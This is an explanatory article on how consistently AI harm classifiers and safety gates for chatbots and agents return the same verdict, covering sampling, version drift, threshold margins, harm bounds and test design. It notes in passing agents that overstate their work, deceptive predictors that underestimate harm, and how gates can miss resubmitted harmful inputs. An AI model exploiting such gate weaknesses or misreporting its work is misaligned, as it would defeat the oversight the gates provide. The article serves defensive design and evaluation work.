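# Repeatability of AI harm judgments across runs and model versions

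## What a harm verdict is and what it means for it to repeat

A harm estimator is a model that judges how harmful a text or a planned software action is. It returns either a label, such as "harmful" or "safe", or a number that other software converts into a label. The final label for one input is the verdict. Companies that run chatbots, forums or AI agents (programs in which a language model operates tools on its own) use verdicts to decide, for example, whether a question reaches the chatbot or whether a command runs immediately or waits for a person. The part of the system that lets things through or stops them is the gate.

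Unlike most software, a harm estimator can give different results for the same input, so people who build on one have to consider repeatability. The same text, sent twice within a minute, can be judged "harmful" once and "safe" once. It can also be judged "safe" for months and then "harmful" from the day the provider replaces the model. A changed verdict on an unchanged input is called a flip, and these two kinds of flip have different causes and remedies.

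### One request through a gate

Suppose a user asks a shop's chatbot which household cleaners are dangerous to mix. The shop's software sends the question to an estimator before the chatbot receives it. OpenAI's free estimator, for example, gives a gate a yes or no and a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories of harm, including violence, self-harm and "illicit" (advice on how to commit illegal acts). A field named "flagged" gives an overall yes or no.

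This kind of number is called a harm score. The shop can use the overall yes or no as its verdict, or it can set a threshold, say 0.5 on the "illicit" score. The question about cleaners is then allowed if it scores 0.46 and blocked if it scores 0.53. The choice of 0.5 is arbitrary. One of the guard models in *NodeSyn* (2026) required a probability above 0.6 for a verdict of "harmful". *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes a classifier with two thresholds, because it scores a chatbot's answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time as the answer appears. It returns "unsafe" as soon as a single token scores 0.975 or two tokens in a row score 0.70.

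A verdict changes only when the score crosses the threshold, however much or little the score moves. With a threshold of 0.5, the score for the cleaners question can vary between 0.05 and 0.30 from one call to the next without changing the verdict, but variation between 0.49 and 0.51 would flip it constantly.

The operator decides separately what to do with a verdict. Cloudflare's *Keep AI interactions secure and risk-free with Guardrails in AI Gateway* describes a gate that checks the user's prompt with Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta. The operator's settings determine whether the gate blocks a prompt judged harmful or flags it and lets it through. The operator also needs a rule for when no verdict arrives, since OpenAI's service can return an error instead of scores.

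The input can also be an action. *Jev in the Wild* (2026) describes pi-jev, an add-on for AI agents that intercepts a command or file edit before it runs. It sends the user's request and the details of the action to an estimator, with questions such as whether the action would destroy something, leak data or go beyond what the user asked for. Pi-jev compares the answers with its thresholds, and its settings determine whether the user has to confirm.

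A more ambitious design has the estimator forecast consequences instead of describing the text. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* proposes a model that estimates how likely releasing an answer is to cause one of a list of harms, and how likely the same harms are if the system releases nothing. In its toy example, a user asks whether certain steps would yield five grams of a deadly toxin. The model puts the chance of harm from answering at 30%, and the system withholds the answer. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) formalizes the proposal and recommends a cautious threshold to allow for error in the estimate. Such a threshold is sensible for any gate whose scores vary.

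### Three kinds of estimator

The oldest kind is the trained safety classifier. Its developers train a model on many texts that people or other models have labelled as harmful or safe, until it reproduces the labels. OpenAI's moderation model, HaloGuard and Llama Guard are examples. Training mostly fixes the definition of harm. A change of policy can therefore require new labelled data, as Mazzoni and Failla (2026) point out in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*.

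Some of these classifiers are language models that write their verdict. Llama Guard, for example, starts its output with "safe" or "unsafe". Before writing a word, the model assigns a probability to each possible word. *TWGuard* (2026) uses these probabilities to calculate a harm score. If the first word is "unsafe", the score is that word's probability, and if it is "safe", the score is one minus that word's probability. A gate that uses only the word treats an "unsafe" verdict with a score of 0.98 the same as one with a score of 0.52.

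The second kind is a general language model, such as GPT or Claude, instructed to act as a judge. The operator writes the policy into the prompt in ordinary language and can change it in an afternoon. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems from 17 developers. The best general and specialised systems detected 93–96% of harmful content, with no significant difference between them, though the specialised systems typically ran about five times faster. On jailbreaks, which are requests disguised to get past safeguards, the general models had the higher median detection rate on three of four datasets. The important difference for repeatability is that a general model's judgment depends on the wording of the prompt as well as on the model, so both have to stay fixed when a test is repeated.

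The newest kind, which Tang and Zheng (2026) define in *Typed Decision Models*, takes a text and one or more questions, each with a fixed list of permitted answers, and returns a probability for every answer but no free text. The first commercial example was Jev, which TypeSafe released in September 2026. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) gave Jev a yes/no question about harm, with a written definition and a few fixed examples, and used the probability of "yes" as the harm score. Because the model writes nothing, random word choice can't affect the score, but its output can still vary between runs. Tang and Zheng cite a test in which 4 of 510 labels changed when the researchers sent identical requests again.

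### Sampling, temperature and seed

A language model produces text one word at a time. It assigns a probability to every word that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The picking is called sampling, and it is the first source of variation most people notice.

Suppose a judge's next word is its verdict, and for the cleaners question it gives "harmful" a probability of 0.7 and "safe" a probability of 0.3. The computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 and writes "harmful" if the number is below 0.7 and "safe" otherwise. Two runs with the same probabilities can therefore produce different verdicts, such as "harmful" on a draw of 0.42 and "safe" on a draw of 0.88.

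The temperature setting controls how much chance enters this choice. In the usual formula, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities stay at 0.7 and 0.3. At 0.5, they become 0.49 and 0.09, which rescale to about 0.84 and 0.16. At 0.2, the probability of "harmful" is almost 99%. At zero, the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the most likely word instead. The verdict is then "harmful", and the output doesn't show that the other verdict had a 30% probability.

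A model's replies can vary even at a low temperature. The University of New Mexico's teaching page *The temperature parameter* (2026) shows one model's replies to a request for an unconventional cat's name. At a temperature of 0.2, all three replies suggested "Sir Whiskerflame", two of them with the surname "von Purrington", in slightly different sentences. Similarly, when a judge writes an explanation before its verdict, the explanation varies from run to run but the verdict often stays the same. The verdict can change, though, because each sampled word becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next one. An explanation that opens with the danger of chlorine gas can lead to a different verdict from one that opens with household safety.

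The random seed is the number from which a computer generates its random-looking draws, and the same seed always produces the same draws. Cohere, a provider of language models, tells its customers that repeating a seed in consecutive requests will reproduce the same output, but warns that model updates may change this. For example, if an update lowers the probability of "harmful" from 0.70 to 0.65, a draw of 0.68 that used to give "harmful" now gives "safe", even with the same seed.

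A harm verdict can change between runs even at temperature zero or with a fixed seed. Anthropic states in its documentation that results are not fully deterministic even at a temperature of 0.0. Microsoft says that responses from its service can still vary when the seed is the same and the service reports the same model and configuration. The remaining variation comes from the system that runs the model, and it has to be measured because no setting eliminates it.

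### A refusal is not a verdict

When a chatbot replies "I can't help with that", it judges the request and answers it in a single step. It returns no label or score, and the operator has no threshold to adjust. Someone has to read the reply and decide whether it counts as a refusal, which is hard when the chatbot declines part of a request and fulfils the rest. The chatbot may also have declined for a reason other than harm.

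Research on whether a chatbot refuses a request is easy to confuse with research on whether a model labels it harmful. Waibl and colleagues distinguish tests of guardrails from collections such as HarmBench and JailbreakBench, which test whether a chatbot refuses. They object to scoring guardrails on the prompts in those collections, many of which were tuned against one particular chatbot. The same caution applies to repeatability. If a chatbot refuses a request on four days out of five, that shows how consistently it refuses. Measuring how consistently the same model labels the request requires a separate test that asks only for a label.

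The text being judged can also be a refusal. Lenin and colleagues label by content alone, so an answer that opens with an apology but then gives the procedure is unsafe. OpenAI warns that a proper refusal can be flagged if it discusses the harmful subject. A judge can also refuse to label the text. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, found a few such cases among language models that compare pairs of answers, and left them out of their results because they were rare. A gate can't leave these cases out, because a request is waiting for its decision.

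### Repeating, agreeing and being right

An estimator is repeatable if the same version, run with the same settings on the same input, returns the same verdict each time. Repeatability alone does not make an estimator useful, since one that returns "safe" for every input is perfectly repeatable.

Accuracy is agreement with the right answer, which in practice is a label people have agreed on under a written policy. Real estimators can be very consistent and still be wrong. An early version of HaloGuard judged the user's question and ignored the chatbot's answer. When Lenin and colleagues tested it on pairs of answers to the same question, one safe and one unsafe, it handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly. Running it again would not have exposed the fault. Lukassen and colleagues found that models of Jev's type can also be repeatable but inaccurate. When used to pick the better of two answers,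 these models gave the same verdict on a repeated prompt more consistently than the language-model judges of 2026, but a typical model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42% when the researchers rewrote the better answer in an emotional tone.

An estimator can give the same wrong verdict on every run, so high repeatability doesn't guarantee accuracy. But low repeatability limits accuracy, because an estimator that calls a harmful text "harmful" on 70% of runs is wrong about that text on the other 30%.

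Agreement between versions is a third property. Two versions can each repeat their own verdicts perfectly and still disagree with each other, and an improvement in accuracy makes some disagreement unavoidable. Suppose the old version is right on 950 of 1,000 test inputs and the new one on 970. With only two possible verdicts, they disagree exactly where one is right and the other is wrong. That happens on 20 inputs if the new version's 30 errors are all among the old version's 50, and on 80 if none of the errors overlap. Accuracy rises by two percentage points in both cases, but 80 changed verdicts make much more work than 20 for an operator who has built exceptions and review queues around the old ones.

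### Pinned names and moving names

To compare versions, an operator has to know which version is running, and the model name in the software may not identify it. OpenAI states that it plans to continuously upgrade the moderation model behind the name "omni-moderation-latest", and that policies relying on its scores may need recalibration over time. After an upgrade, the shop's threshold of 0.5 would apply to a different model's scores, even though no one at the shop had changed the code.

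A pinned version is a model with a dated or numbered name that the provider says it will not reassign to a different model. Tang and Zheng report that two studies of Jev recorded the name "jev-1.13-20260917", which has the right form. But a name is pinned only if the provider has made that promise, so an operator should look for it in writing. An operator who downloads a model with public weights, such as HaloGuard, can keep the file.

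Even when a provider keeps a pinned model unchanged, the computers it runs on may change. For this reason, OpenAI has returned a "system fingerprint" with some replies, which identifies the combination of model weights, infrastructure and other configuration that produced the text. Drift is a change in verdicts or scores on fixed inputs that comes from a new model or a new way of serving the old one. It can happen under a pinned name or a moving one, but with a moving name the provider has announced it in advance.

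### Ten runs on one input

Suppose the shop sends the earlier cleaners question to its estimator ten times, with the version and every setting fixed. Seven runs return "harmful" and three "safe".

Inputs like this are probably a minority. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) had a language model judge 774 agent transcripts eight times each, and 91.1% received the same verdict every time. The model was judging whether the agent had overstated its work, not whether something was harmful. Most of the split verdicts were between two neighbouring labels with an unclear boundary.

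An input's flag probability, written q, is the share of repeated runs that call it harmful, and the ten runs here put it at 0.7. A harm score of 0.7 is different. If an estimator scores the input 0.7 on every run and the threshold is 0.5, it calls the input harmful every time, so its q is 1. The flag probability describes how this estimator behaves on this text, not the chance that the question is dangerous, and a different estimator could have a q of 0 or 1 on the same text.

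A gate that uses a single run will stop about seven in ten customers who send this question and let the other three through, and no one could explain the difference to them. The gate could instead follow the majority verdict from several runs, which here would stop the question. It could also stop any question with at least one harmful verdict, or send every split to a person. Each rule treats the same ten verdicts differently, and the right choice depends on how much the shop loses when a question is wrongly stopped and what harm results when one is wrongly let through.

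## How much variation a gate can tolerate

Before testing an estimator, an operator can work out how consistent its judgments need to be, based on how much damage a harmful input does if it gets through, how many inputs the gate handles, and how often the same input comes back. It is better to set the limit before testing, because someone who has already seen an estimator flip its judgment on 2% of inputs will be tempted to decide that 2% is fine.

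### What follows from the flag probability

A gate that flags an input with probability q on each run will let it through with probability 1 − q if the input is harmful, and wrongly stop it with probability q if the input is harmless. An operator therefore needs to set a minimum acceptable q for harmful inputs and a maximum acceptable q for harmless ones.

Two runs disagree when one returns "harmful" and the other "safe". This can happen in either order, each with probability q(1 − q), so the total probability of disagreement is 2q(1 − q). For the shop's question about cleaners, where q is 0.7, that is 42%. Disagreement is highest, at 50%, when q is 0.5, and falls to just under 2% at 0.99 and 0.2% at 0.999.

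Measuring disagreement doesn't require knowing the right label. But a requirement can't rest on disagreement alone, because the formula gives the same result for a harmful input with a q of 0.99 and one with a q of 0.01, and the second gets through 99 times in 100.

The arithmetic for repeated runs also assumes that the runs are independent, meaning that one result doesn't help predict the next. This is reasonable when the variation comes from random word choice, but less safe when it comes from the computers that serve the model, because a fault there could affect every call for an hour. An input with a q of 0.99 over a month might have a q of 0 for one afternoon.

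### Two gates that both miss 1%

Suppose two gates each miss 1% of harmful inputs. The consistent gate misses the same 1% on every run, while the erratic gate has a 1% chance of missing any given harmful input on each run.

If people submit each harmful input once, the gates perform equally well. If they submit each one 100 times, the consistent gate still lets through the same 1%. The erratic gate stops a given input all 100 times with probability 0.99^100, or 37%, so 63% of the inputs get through at least once.

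Most real estimators are probably somewhere in between, giving the same verdict every time on most inputs and varying on a few. A mixed gate that always stops 98% of harmful inputs and decides the other 2% as if by coin toss also misses 1% on a single run.

| Gate | Two runs disagree | Passed after 1 submission | After 10 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 0% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Mixed | 1% | 1% | 2% | 2% |
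| Erratic | 2% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

The mixed and erratic gates look similar in a test that runs every input twice, with disagreement of 1% and 2% respectively. But after 100 submissions of each input, the mixed gate has passed 2% of the inputs and the erratic gate 63%, because they differ in how q is spread over the inputs. For any given miss rate on a single run, the erratic gate is the worst case under independent resubmission and the consistent gate is the best, so an operator who knows only the miss rate has to plan for 63%.

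The case for the consistent gate is strongest when letting one harmful request through does lasting damage, as when a chatbot gives out a dangerous procedure or an agent deletes a database. Its faults are also easier to find and fix, because one run over a labelled collection exposes every miss in it and a correction stays effective. Resubmission can also be innocent, since software retries after a timeout and people press "send" again when a page is slow.

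The erratic gate has advantages too. If 10,000 copies of one scam message arrive at a forum from different accounts, the erratic gate lets about 100 through, while the consistent gate lets through none or, if the message belongs to the 1% it misses, all 10,000. When harm requires several actions to get past the gate, random misses are also less likely to let them all through. Two independent misses at 1% each occur together 1 time in 10,000, while a consistent gate with a blind spot for the whole subject would miss both actions. An operator can also reduce random misses by taking several verdicts on each input, but this doesn't help with an input that the estimator gets wrong every time.

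The consistent gate is better for controlling access to irreversible actions or dangerous information, but the erratic one is no worse, and may be preferable, for a forum that removes bulk spam and can delete a message later.

### The cost to harmless work

Variation also makes a gate block things it should allow, which affects agents most because they call the gate so often. *OSGuard* (2026) describes a gate for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Before each action runs, a language model receives the user's instruction, the current state of the screen and the proposed action, and returns "allowed", "unrelated" or "unsafe", so a task with 1,000 steps needs 1,000 verdicts.

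If q is 0.001 for each harmless step, a harmless task of 1,000 steps finishes without a false alarm with probability 0.999 to the power 1,000, which is about 37%. The gate stops the other 63% of such tasks at least once. (This matches the earlier 63% because an event with a 1 in n chance per try happens at least once in n tries with a probability close to 63%, for any large n.) To interrupt no more than 5% of these tasks, the gate would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 20,000 per step.

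How much variation a gate can tolerate depends on what happens when it blocks an action. In *OSGuard*'s design, the gate returns a short explanation and the agent proposes a revised action from the same state. A false alarm then adds one extra attempt, and a 1,000-step task has about one false alarm on average. That rate is tolerable here, but it would make a gate that ended the task or woke an engineer unusable. The loop does add a risk when the blocked action is harmful, because the agent may propose much the same action again. An operator should count those proposals as resubmissions.

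The unit of the requirement also matters for long tasks. *G-CARB* (2026) limits harm per episode, meaning one complete run of an agent, and compares this with a rate per permitted step. Suppose an agent takes 999 harmless steps and leaks a customer file on the 1,000th. The harm rate per step is 0.1%, and the agent could lower it further by taking more harmless steps. *G-CARB* counts the whole episode as harmful once harm has occurred, whatever follows. An operator who cares about leaks should use the per-episode measure.

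However, a strict limit per episode can force a gate to block many harmless actions. *G-CARB* calculates this effect for a harmful action with a harmless counterpart that the gate treats identically. Suppose 10% of episodes would end in the harmful action and the operator accepts harm in 1% of episodes. The gate can then allow the harmful action at most one time in ten. Since it can't distinguish the two, it must also block the harmless action at least nine times in ten. Improving repeatability doesn't change this result, and avoiding it requires an estimator that distinguishes the two actions.

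### A margin for scores

When an estimator returns a score, the operator can allow for variation by stopping inputs at a score somewhat below the level that counts as harmful. Laboratories face the same problem when a measurement falls close to a legal limit. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology's guide (JCGM, 2012) distinguishes the limit on the true value from the limit on the measured value, and calls the interval between them a guard band.

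The average score an input would get over a great many runs is a gate's counterpart to the true value in measurement. Suppose an operator must stop every input that averages 0.50 or more, and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.03. If the threshold is also 0.50, an input that averages exactly 0.50 gets through on half of its runs. UKAS's *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2024), written by Britain's accreditation body for testing laboratories, gives the same 50% risk for a measurement at the limit.

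To cut that to 1 in 1,000, the operator has to move the threshold down. If the scores follow a normal distribution, 1 in 1,000 of them is more than 3.09 standard deviations below the average. The threshold is therefore:

0.50 − 3.09 × 0.03 = 0.407

So the gate has to stop everything from about 0.41 up. Inputs well above the harm limit will then rarely get through. One that averages 0.55 does so about once in a million runs. UKAS describes a smaller guard band, roughly two standard deviations wide, as typical. That leaves a risk of 2.5%, and in this example it would put the threshold at 0.44.

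The margin also makes the gate stop more harmless inputs. An input that averages 0.45 is below the harm limit and would get through on 95% of runs with a threshold of 0.50, but on only 8% with a threshold of 0.407. An input has to average below about 0.31 to be wrongly stopped on no more than 1 in 1,000 runs. JCGM calls the risk of a wrong pass consumer's risk and the risk of a wrong stop producer's risk, and treats the balance between them as a business or policy decision. UKAS also allows rules with a third outcome, such as a retest, and a gate can similarly send inputs with scores in the doubtful range to a person.

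An update can reduce the margin without making the scores vary more. JCGM's method assumes that the laboratory has already corrected for every known systematic error, and an update that lowers all scores by 0.05 is such an error. An input that used to average 0.50 now averages 0.45. The threshold of 0.407 is only 1.42 standard deviations below that, so the pass rate at the old harm limit rises from 0.1% to about 8%. Repeated runs on the new version would not reveal the shift, because the standard deviation is still 0.03. To allow for a drop of this size in advance, the operator would have to set the threshold at about 0.36.

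The figure of 3.09 also depends heavily on the assumption that scores are normally distributed. A judge that writes an explanation before scoring may give an input 0.8 on most runs and 0.2 on the rest. If an operator knows only the standard deviation, a margin of 3.09 standard deviations guarantees only a pass rate below about 9.5% (by Cantelli's inequality). An operator who needs a pass rate of 1 in 1,000 has to look at the lowest scores in actual runs.

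A steady score also matters more when the harm limit is low. With a standard deviation of 0.03 and a limit of 0.05, the calculation puts the threshold below zero, so the gate would have to stop everything. Scores often vary less near zero than in the middle of the scale, so the operator should measure the variation near the gate's limit.

A gate that returns only labels has no such margin. UKAS discusses a comparable case, tests in which a person classifies something. In its hypothetical example, an examiner who judges odours may report a result only after showing a reliability of at least 99.5% in a daily proficiency test. A minimum q, checked regularly on known inputs, would serve the same purpose for a gate.

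An operator can also choose the threshold by fitting it to labelled examples, as *CORA* (2026) does for agents that operate mobile phone apps. *CORA* limits the share of all actions that are both harmful and scored low enough to run. If 1 action in 1,000 is harmful and the gate misses 1% of those, the share is 1 in 100,000. This limit accounts for run-to-run variation, provided that the calibration scores vary in the same way as the live ones. But the share is an average over actions, and it would be the same for the consistent and erratic gates. An operator who expects resubmission also needs a limit on q.

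### Rejecting actions by a bound on harm

A score margin protects against variation around the estimator's average but doesn't help if that average is too low. A more ambitious approach is to bound the true probability of harm. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose that a gate reject an action whenever a cautious estimate of its harm probability exceeds a fixed limit, C. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio presents the idea as an addition to safety tests, which are useful but not sufficient.

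The method begins with many theories of how the world works. Each has a prior weight, which is its plausibility before any data, and observations raise or lower it. Each theory also gives its own probability that an action will cause harm. Suppose an agent wants to run a command, and three theories remain:

| Theory of what the command does | Plausibility | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Clears temporary files | 0.6 | 1% |
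| Clears files that someone may need | 0.3 | 5% |
| Deletes shared data | 0.1 | 40% |

The ordinary estimate is the average weighted by plausibility, 6.1%. With C at 10%, a gate that uses this average lets the command run. But if the third theory is true, the command carries a 40% risk.

Bengio and colleagues instead look for a theory that is both plausible and pessimistic. They multiply each theory's plausibility by its harm probability, which here gives 0.006, 0.015 and 0.040, and take the theory with the highest product. That theory's harm probability, 40%, becomes the bound, so the gate rejects the command. They prove that after enough independent observations from an unchanging source, this bound is at least as high as the true probability of harm.

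Real data seldom meet those conditions, so the paper also gives a version of the bound for a changing source. It goes through the theories from most to least plausible and keeps each one whose plausibility is at least a fraction α of the running total, including its own. The bound is the highest harm probability among the theories kept. With α at 0.05, all three theories stay and the bound is 40%. With α at 0.2, the third theory drops out, because 0.1 is less than 0.2 × 1.0, and the bound falls to 5%, so the choice of α determines whether the command runs.

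The bound is guaranteed to hold at every step with probability at least 1 − δ if α is less than δ times the true theory's prior weight. If the true theory started with a weight of 1% and the operator wants 95% confidence, α has to be below 0.0005. With α that small, the gate has to account for many unlikely theories.

Bengio and colleagues tested this on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms and at most 25 turns per episode. If a reward is too high, the machine explodes and the episode ends. Over 10,000 episodes, gates with α close to 0 rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. Gates with α close to 1 rejected few actions, and the machine exploded often. For actions with a true harm probability of 50%, the bound was usually too low when α was large.

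Even with a gate that used the true probability of harm for every action, explosions were frequent when the limit per action, C, was 0.1. Small risks build up over many actions, just as small miss rates do. If every action carries a 10% risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 actions is 93%. Keeping the risk for the whole episode to 10% would require a limit of about 0.4% per action. The limit therefore has to account for the number of actions, even when the estimates are exact and perfectly repeatable.

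### When the bound is a random draw

The proofs treat the bound as a fixed number determined by the data, the theories and the proposed action. They require that the true theory has a prior weight above zero, and that the system can calculate the plausibility of the theories and find the cautious one. A practical system could only approximate this, and Bengio and colleagues list the effect of approximation error among their open problems. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which sets out the broader Scientist AI proposal, similarly assumes that each query has a unique correct probability according to the system's model of the world, and that the output approximates it. The paper suggests confidence intervals for the error that comes from limited computation.

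Suppose the system finds its cautious theory by drawing ten theories at random, in proportion to their plausibility, and using the highest harm probability among them. In the example above, all ten draws miss the third theory with probability 0.9 to the power 10, or 35%. The bound is then 5% or lower, and the command runs. In the other 65% of runs, the bound is 40% and the gate stops the command. This doesn't contradict the proof, but the gate has a q of 0.65 for this command. The system would need 66 draws to reduce the pass rate to 1 in 1,000.

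If the harm probability under each theory is exact, an incomplete search for the highest one can only return a number that is correct or too low. Errors in the individual probabilities can go either way. If those errors are symmetrical, a bound that is only just high enough will fall below the true risk on about half of all runs, while a looser bound can tolerate some error. Variation is therefore most likely to make the bound fail when it is close to the true risk, which is also when the method works best.

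*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* comes closer to dealing with this. It defines its predictor as a function that keeps no memory between queries and returns one number for each. But it also allows that number to be an average over randomly sampled explanations, so the same query can produce a different number next time even without memory. For decisions at a threshold, the paper adds a safety margin. If the estimate is within some distance of the correct probability, with a failure chance of at most β, the operator stays that distance inside the limit. When each run draws a fresh estimate, β applies to every run. A β of 1% per query therefore allows up to a 63% chance of at least one failure over 100 independent submissions, the same as for the erratic gate.

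The gate's decision depends on the difference between two harm estimates, one with the answer released and one without. If both vary independently by the same amount, their difference varies 1.41 times as much as either one, and the margin has to grow by the same factor. The paper's main safety theorem doesn't help an operator set this margin, because it covers deceptive predictors that underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many queries, and random variation produces honest, uncoordinated errors.

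The paper separates the threshold for each answer from a limit on the risk of the whole deployment, because many answers that are each acceptable can together pose an unacceptable risk. It suggests dividing that limit among the answers and leaves the details to future work. The division is easy for the simpler problem of repeated verdicts.

### The requirement in numbers

Let N be the number of different harmful inputs a gate will face in a year, n the number of times each one arrives, and K the number that the operator can accept getting through. If every run is an independent chance to miss, the highest acceptable miss probability is approximately:

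1 − q = K / (N × n)

This is the cautious choice because it assumes the erratic gate. N and n come from traffic records or, before launch, from a deliberately high guess. K depends on severity and is the hardest to set.

Industrial safety engineers have long set such limits by severity and frequency of use. Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial sensors, publishes the usual table, which has four levels. A protective system that has to act no more than once a year may fail dangerously in at most one of 10 demands at the lowest level and one of 10,000 at the highest. For systems used more often, the table counts dangerous failures per hour, and even the lowest level allows only one in 100,000 hours. To meet that limit, a gate that receives ten harmful inputs an hour could miss at most one in a million. Few AI gates need to meet an industrial standard, but it makes sense to count failures per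 hour for a busy gate, because a miss rate that is acceptable with one harmful input a year may be intolerable with ten an hour.

When the damage can be priced, the operator can also compare costs. The gate in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) lets an action proceed only if the expected loss is no greater than the cost of holding back. If a human review costs $5 and a wrongly deleted database costs $50,000, a review is worthwhile whenever the chance of deletion is above 1 in 10,000. The gate also caps the expected loss and the probability of a large loss, so it can block an action whose expected loss is low if a large loss is too likely.

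The following requirements are illustrations, and an operator would replace the first three numbers in each row.

| Gate | Harmful inputs a year (N) | Submissions of each (n) | Accepted passes a year (K) | Minimum q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop chatbot, questions about chemicals | 1,000 | 2 | 50 | 0.975 |
| Agent that can delete company data | 200 | 5 | 1 | 0.999 |
| Public chatbot, mass-casualty weapons | 50 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.999998 |

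Each gate also needs a limit for harmless inputs. If the shop gets 100,000 harmless questions a year and can accept 500 wrong stops, the average q for those questions can be at most 0.005. If the agent runs 1,000-step tasks and the company accepts an interruption in 5% of them, the limit is about 0.00005 per step. The agent's gate therefore has the stricter limit for harmless inputs, even though people worry more about missed deletions.

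Consistent errors count toward the same allowance as random ones. The best systems in the comparison by Waibl and colleagues missed 4–7% of harmful content. If the shop's estimator always misses the same 4% of its 1,000 harmful questions, that accounts for 40 of the 50 accepted passes. That leaves 10 for random variation on the other 960 questions, so the minimum q for those questions rises from 0.975 to about 0.995.

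In practice, a single estimator can't meet the weapons requirement. Just demonstrating a q of 0.999998 with 95% confidence would take about 1.5 million runs without a miss, so the operator has to change one of the other numbers. If suspending an account after five stopped requests cuts the submissions of each input from 100 to 5, the minimum q falls to 0.99996. That is still very demanding, and a second safeguard whose misses are unrelated to the gate's would help more.

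A gate that uses scores also needs a limit on how far an update may lower them. With the threshold at 0.407 and a standard deviation of 0.03, a drop of 0.023 raises the pass rate at the harm limit from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. If the operator can accept at most 1 in 100, any version that lowers scores near the harm limit by more than 0.023 needs a new threshold before it goes live.

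## How to test whether verdicts repeat

To test repeatability, the operator chooses a set of inputs, fixes the settings, sends each input to the estimator several times, records everything it returns, and calculates how well the runs agree. The procedure is simple, but a few choices can make an estimator look more repeatable than it is.

### Choosing the inputs

Most of the inputs should come at random from the gate's traffic, since the aim is to learn how often real users will get a flipped verdict. Harmful inputs are usually rare in that traffic, so they need a separate set, taken from incident records or written for the test.

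Any estimator looks repeatable when tested on clear-cut inputs, because their scores are far from the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5 and the earlier standard deviation of 0.03, the verdict on an input with an average score of 0.90 will practically never flip, while two runs on an input with an average score of 0.49 will disagree 47% of the time.

Waibl and colleagues built their content-moderation test only from texts that were plainly harmful or plainly harmless. Such texts suit a comparison of detection rates, but verdicts on harder inputs may vary more between runs than the small amount they measured. They make the same point about jailbreaks, which they ran only once and which are designed to lie closer to the decision boundary.

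Borderline inputs need their own group, which requires a way to decide what counts as borderline. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested language models that judge whether an AI agent behaved safely. Each agent transcript in their main collection has two human labels, one under a strict reading of the rules and one under a lenient reading. They called a transcript ambiguous if the labels differed. Only about 10% of the collection is ambiguous, so they drew 150 clear and 150 ambiguous transcripts to have enough of both. Because the grouping was based on human labels, the judge's own instability could not affect it.

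An operator who tests a larger share of borderline inputs than real traffic contains has to report results for clear and borderline inputs separately, or weight them by their share of traffic. If the verdict changes for 0.2% of clear inputs and 8% of borderline ones, a sample split evenly between the two gives an overall rate of 4.1%. In traffic that is 10% borderline, the rate is about 1%.

The inputs on which an estimator's verdicts change may differ from the ones people find difficult. When Weng and colleagues reworded the safety policy without changing its meaning, three of the four main judges changed their verdicts almost as often on clear transcripts as on ambiguous ones. It therefore makes sense to add inputs that scored near the threshold, or whose verdicts flipped, in a pilot run. The results should then exclude the pilot verdicts, because inputs chosen for having flipped will look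 less stable in the pilot than they are.

### Fixing the settings and sending the calls

The test should use the same settings as the live gate, including the policy wording, temperature and maximum reply length. Weng and colleagues propose recording the settings on a standard form called a Judge Card. It lists the model version, the date, the policy, the temperature, the required answer format, the rule for reading answers and retrying, and the number of identical runs. An operator should add the seed and system fingerprint if the provider offers them.

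Every call for a given input has to contain exactly the same text. Software often inserts a date or a request number into a prompt, which can change a verdict. Weng and colleagues added irrelevant details such as version tags and timestamps to their policy, and between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts changed, depending on the judge. Some of those verdicts would also have changed on an identical rerun. The operator also has to switch off any cache of earlier replies, because a cache returns the stored reply instead of running the model again.

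Going through the whole list of inputs ten times is better than sending each input ten times in a row. Runs on the same input are then hours apart, so the test may catch a fault that lasts for an afternoon.

The log should include the verdict, any score, the full reply, the time and the provider's stated reason for ending the reply. Waibl and colleagues did not store that reason in their jailbreak runs, so they later had to infer which replies from Anthropic's Claude models were safety blocks by checking which were empty.

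### Replies without a verdict

Some calls return no label because the judge refuses, the reply breaks off too early or the software can't read it. The operator should decide before the test whether the gate stops on such replies, and score them accordingly.

A gate that stops requests when no verdict arrives will let a customer's harmless question through if one run returns "safe", then block the same question if the next run returns a truncated reply. An analysis that drops the truncated reply will miss this flip.

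Waibl and colleagues sent the same 1,400 prompts five times to gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, at temperature zero. On average, it gave no readable verdict on 19.7% of them, and the count ranged from 260 to 299 between identical runs. At least 39 prompts must therefore have received a verdict on one run and none on another. They leave these replies out of their detection rates, which then measure how often a system is right when it gives a readable verdict. Anyone using a model to decide which requests to let through needs the rate over all requests.

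A provider's own safety filter can also block a call before the judge finishes. Waibl and colleagues count such a block as a "harmful" verdict, which greatly affects the results for some models. Counting blocks raises the share of harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged from 3.5% to 14.4%.

Without a fixed rule for handling unreadable answers, an analyst can only give a range. Gemini-3-Flash, one of the judges that Weng and colleagues tested, often returned answers their software could not read, even after two retries. Beyond the ordinary variation between runs, rewording the policy changed 7.6% of its verdicts if they ignored the unreadable answers and 26.6% if they counted each one as a change. An operator whose gate has a rule for missing verdicts can report a single number instead. If the live gate retries, the test should retry in the same way.

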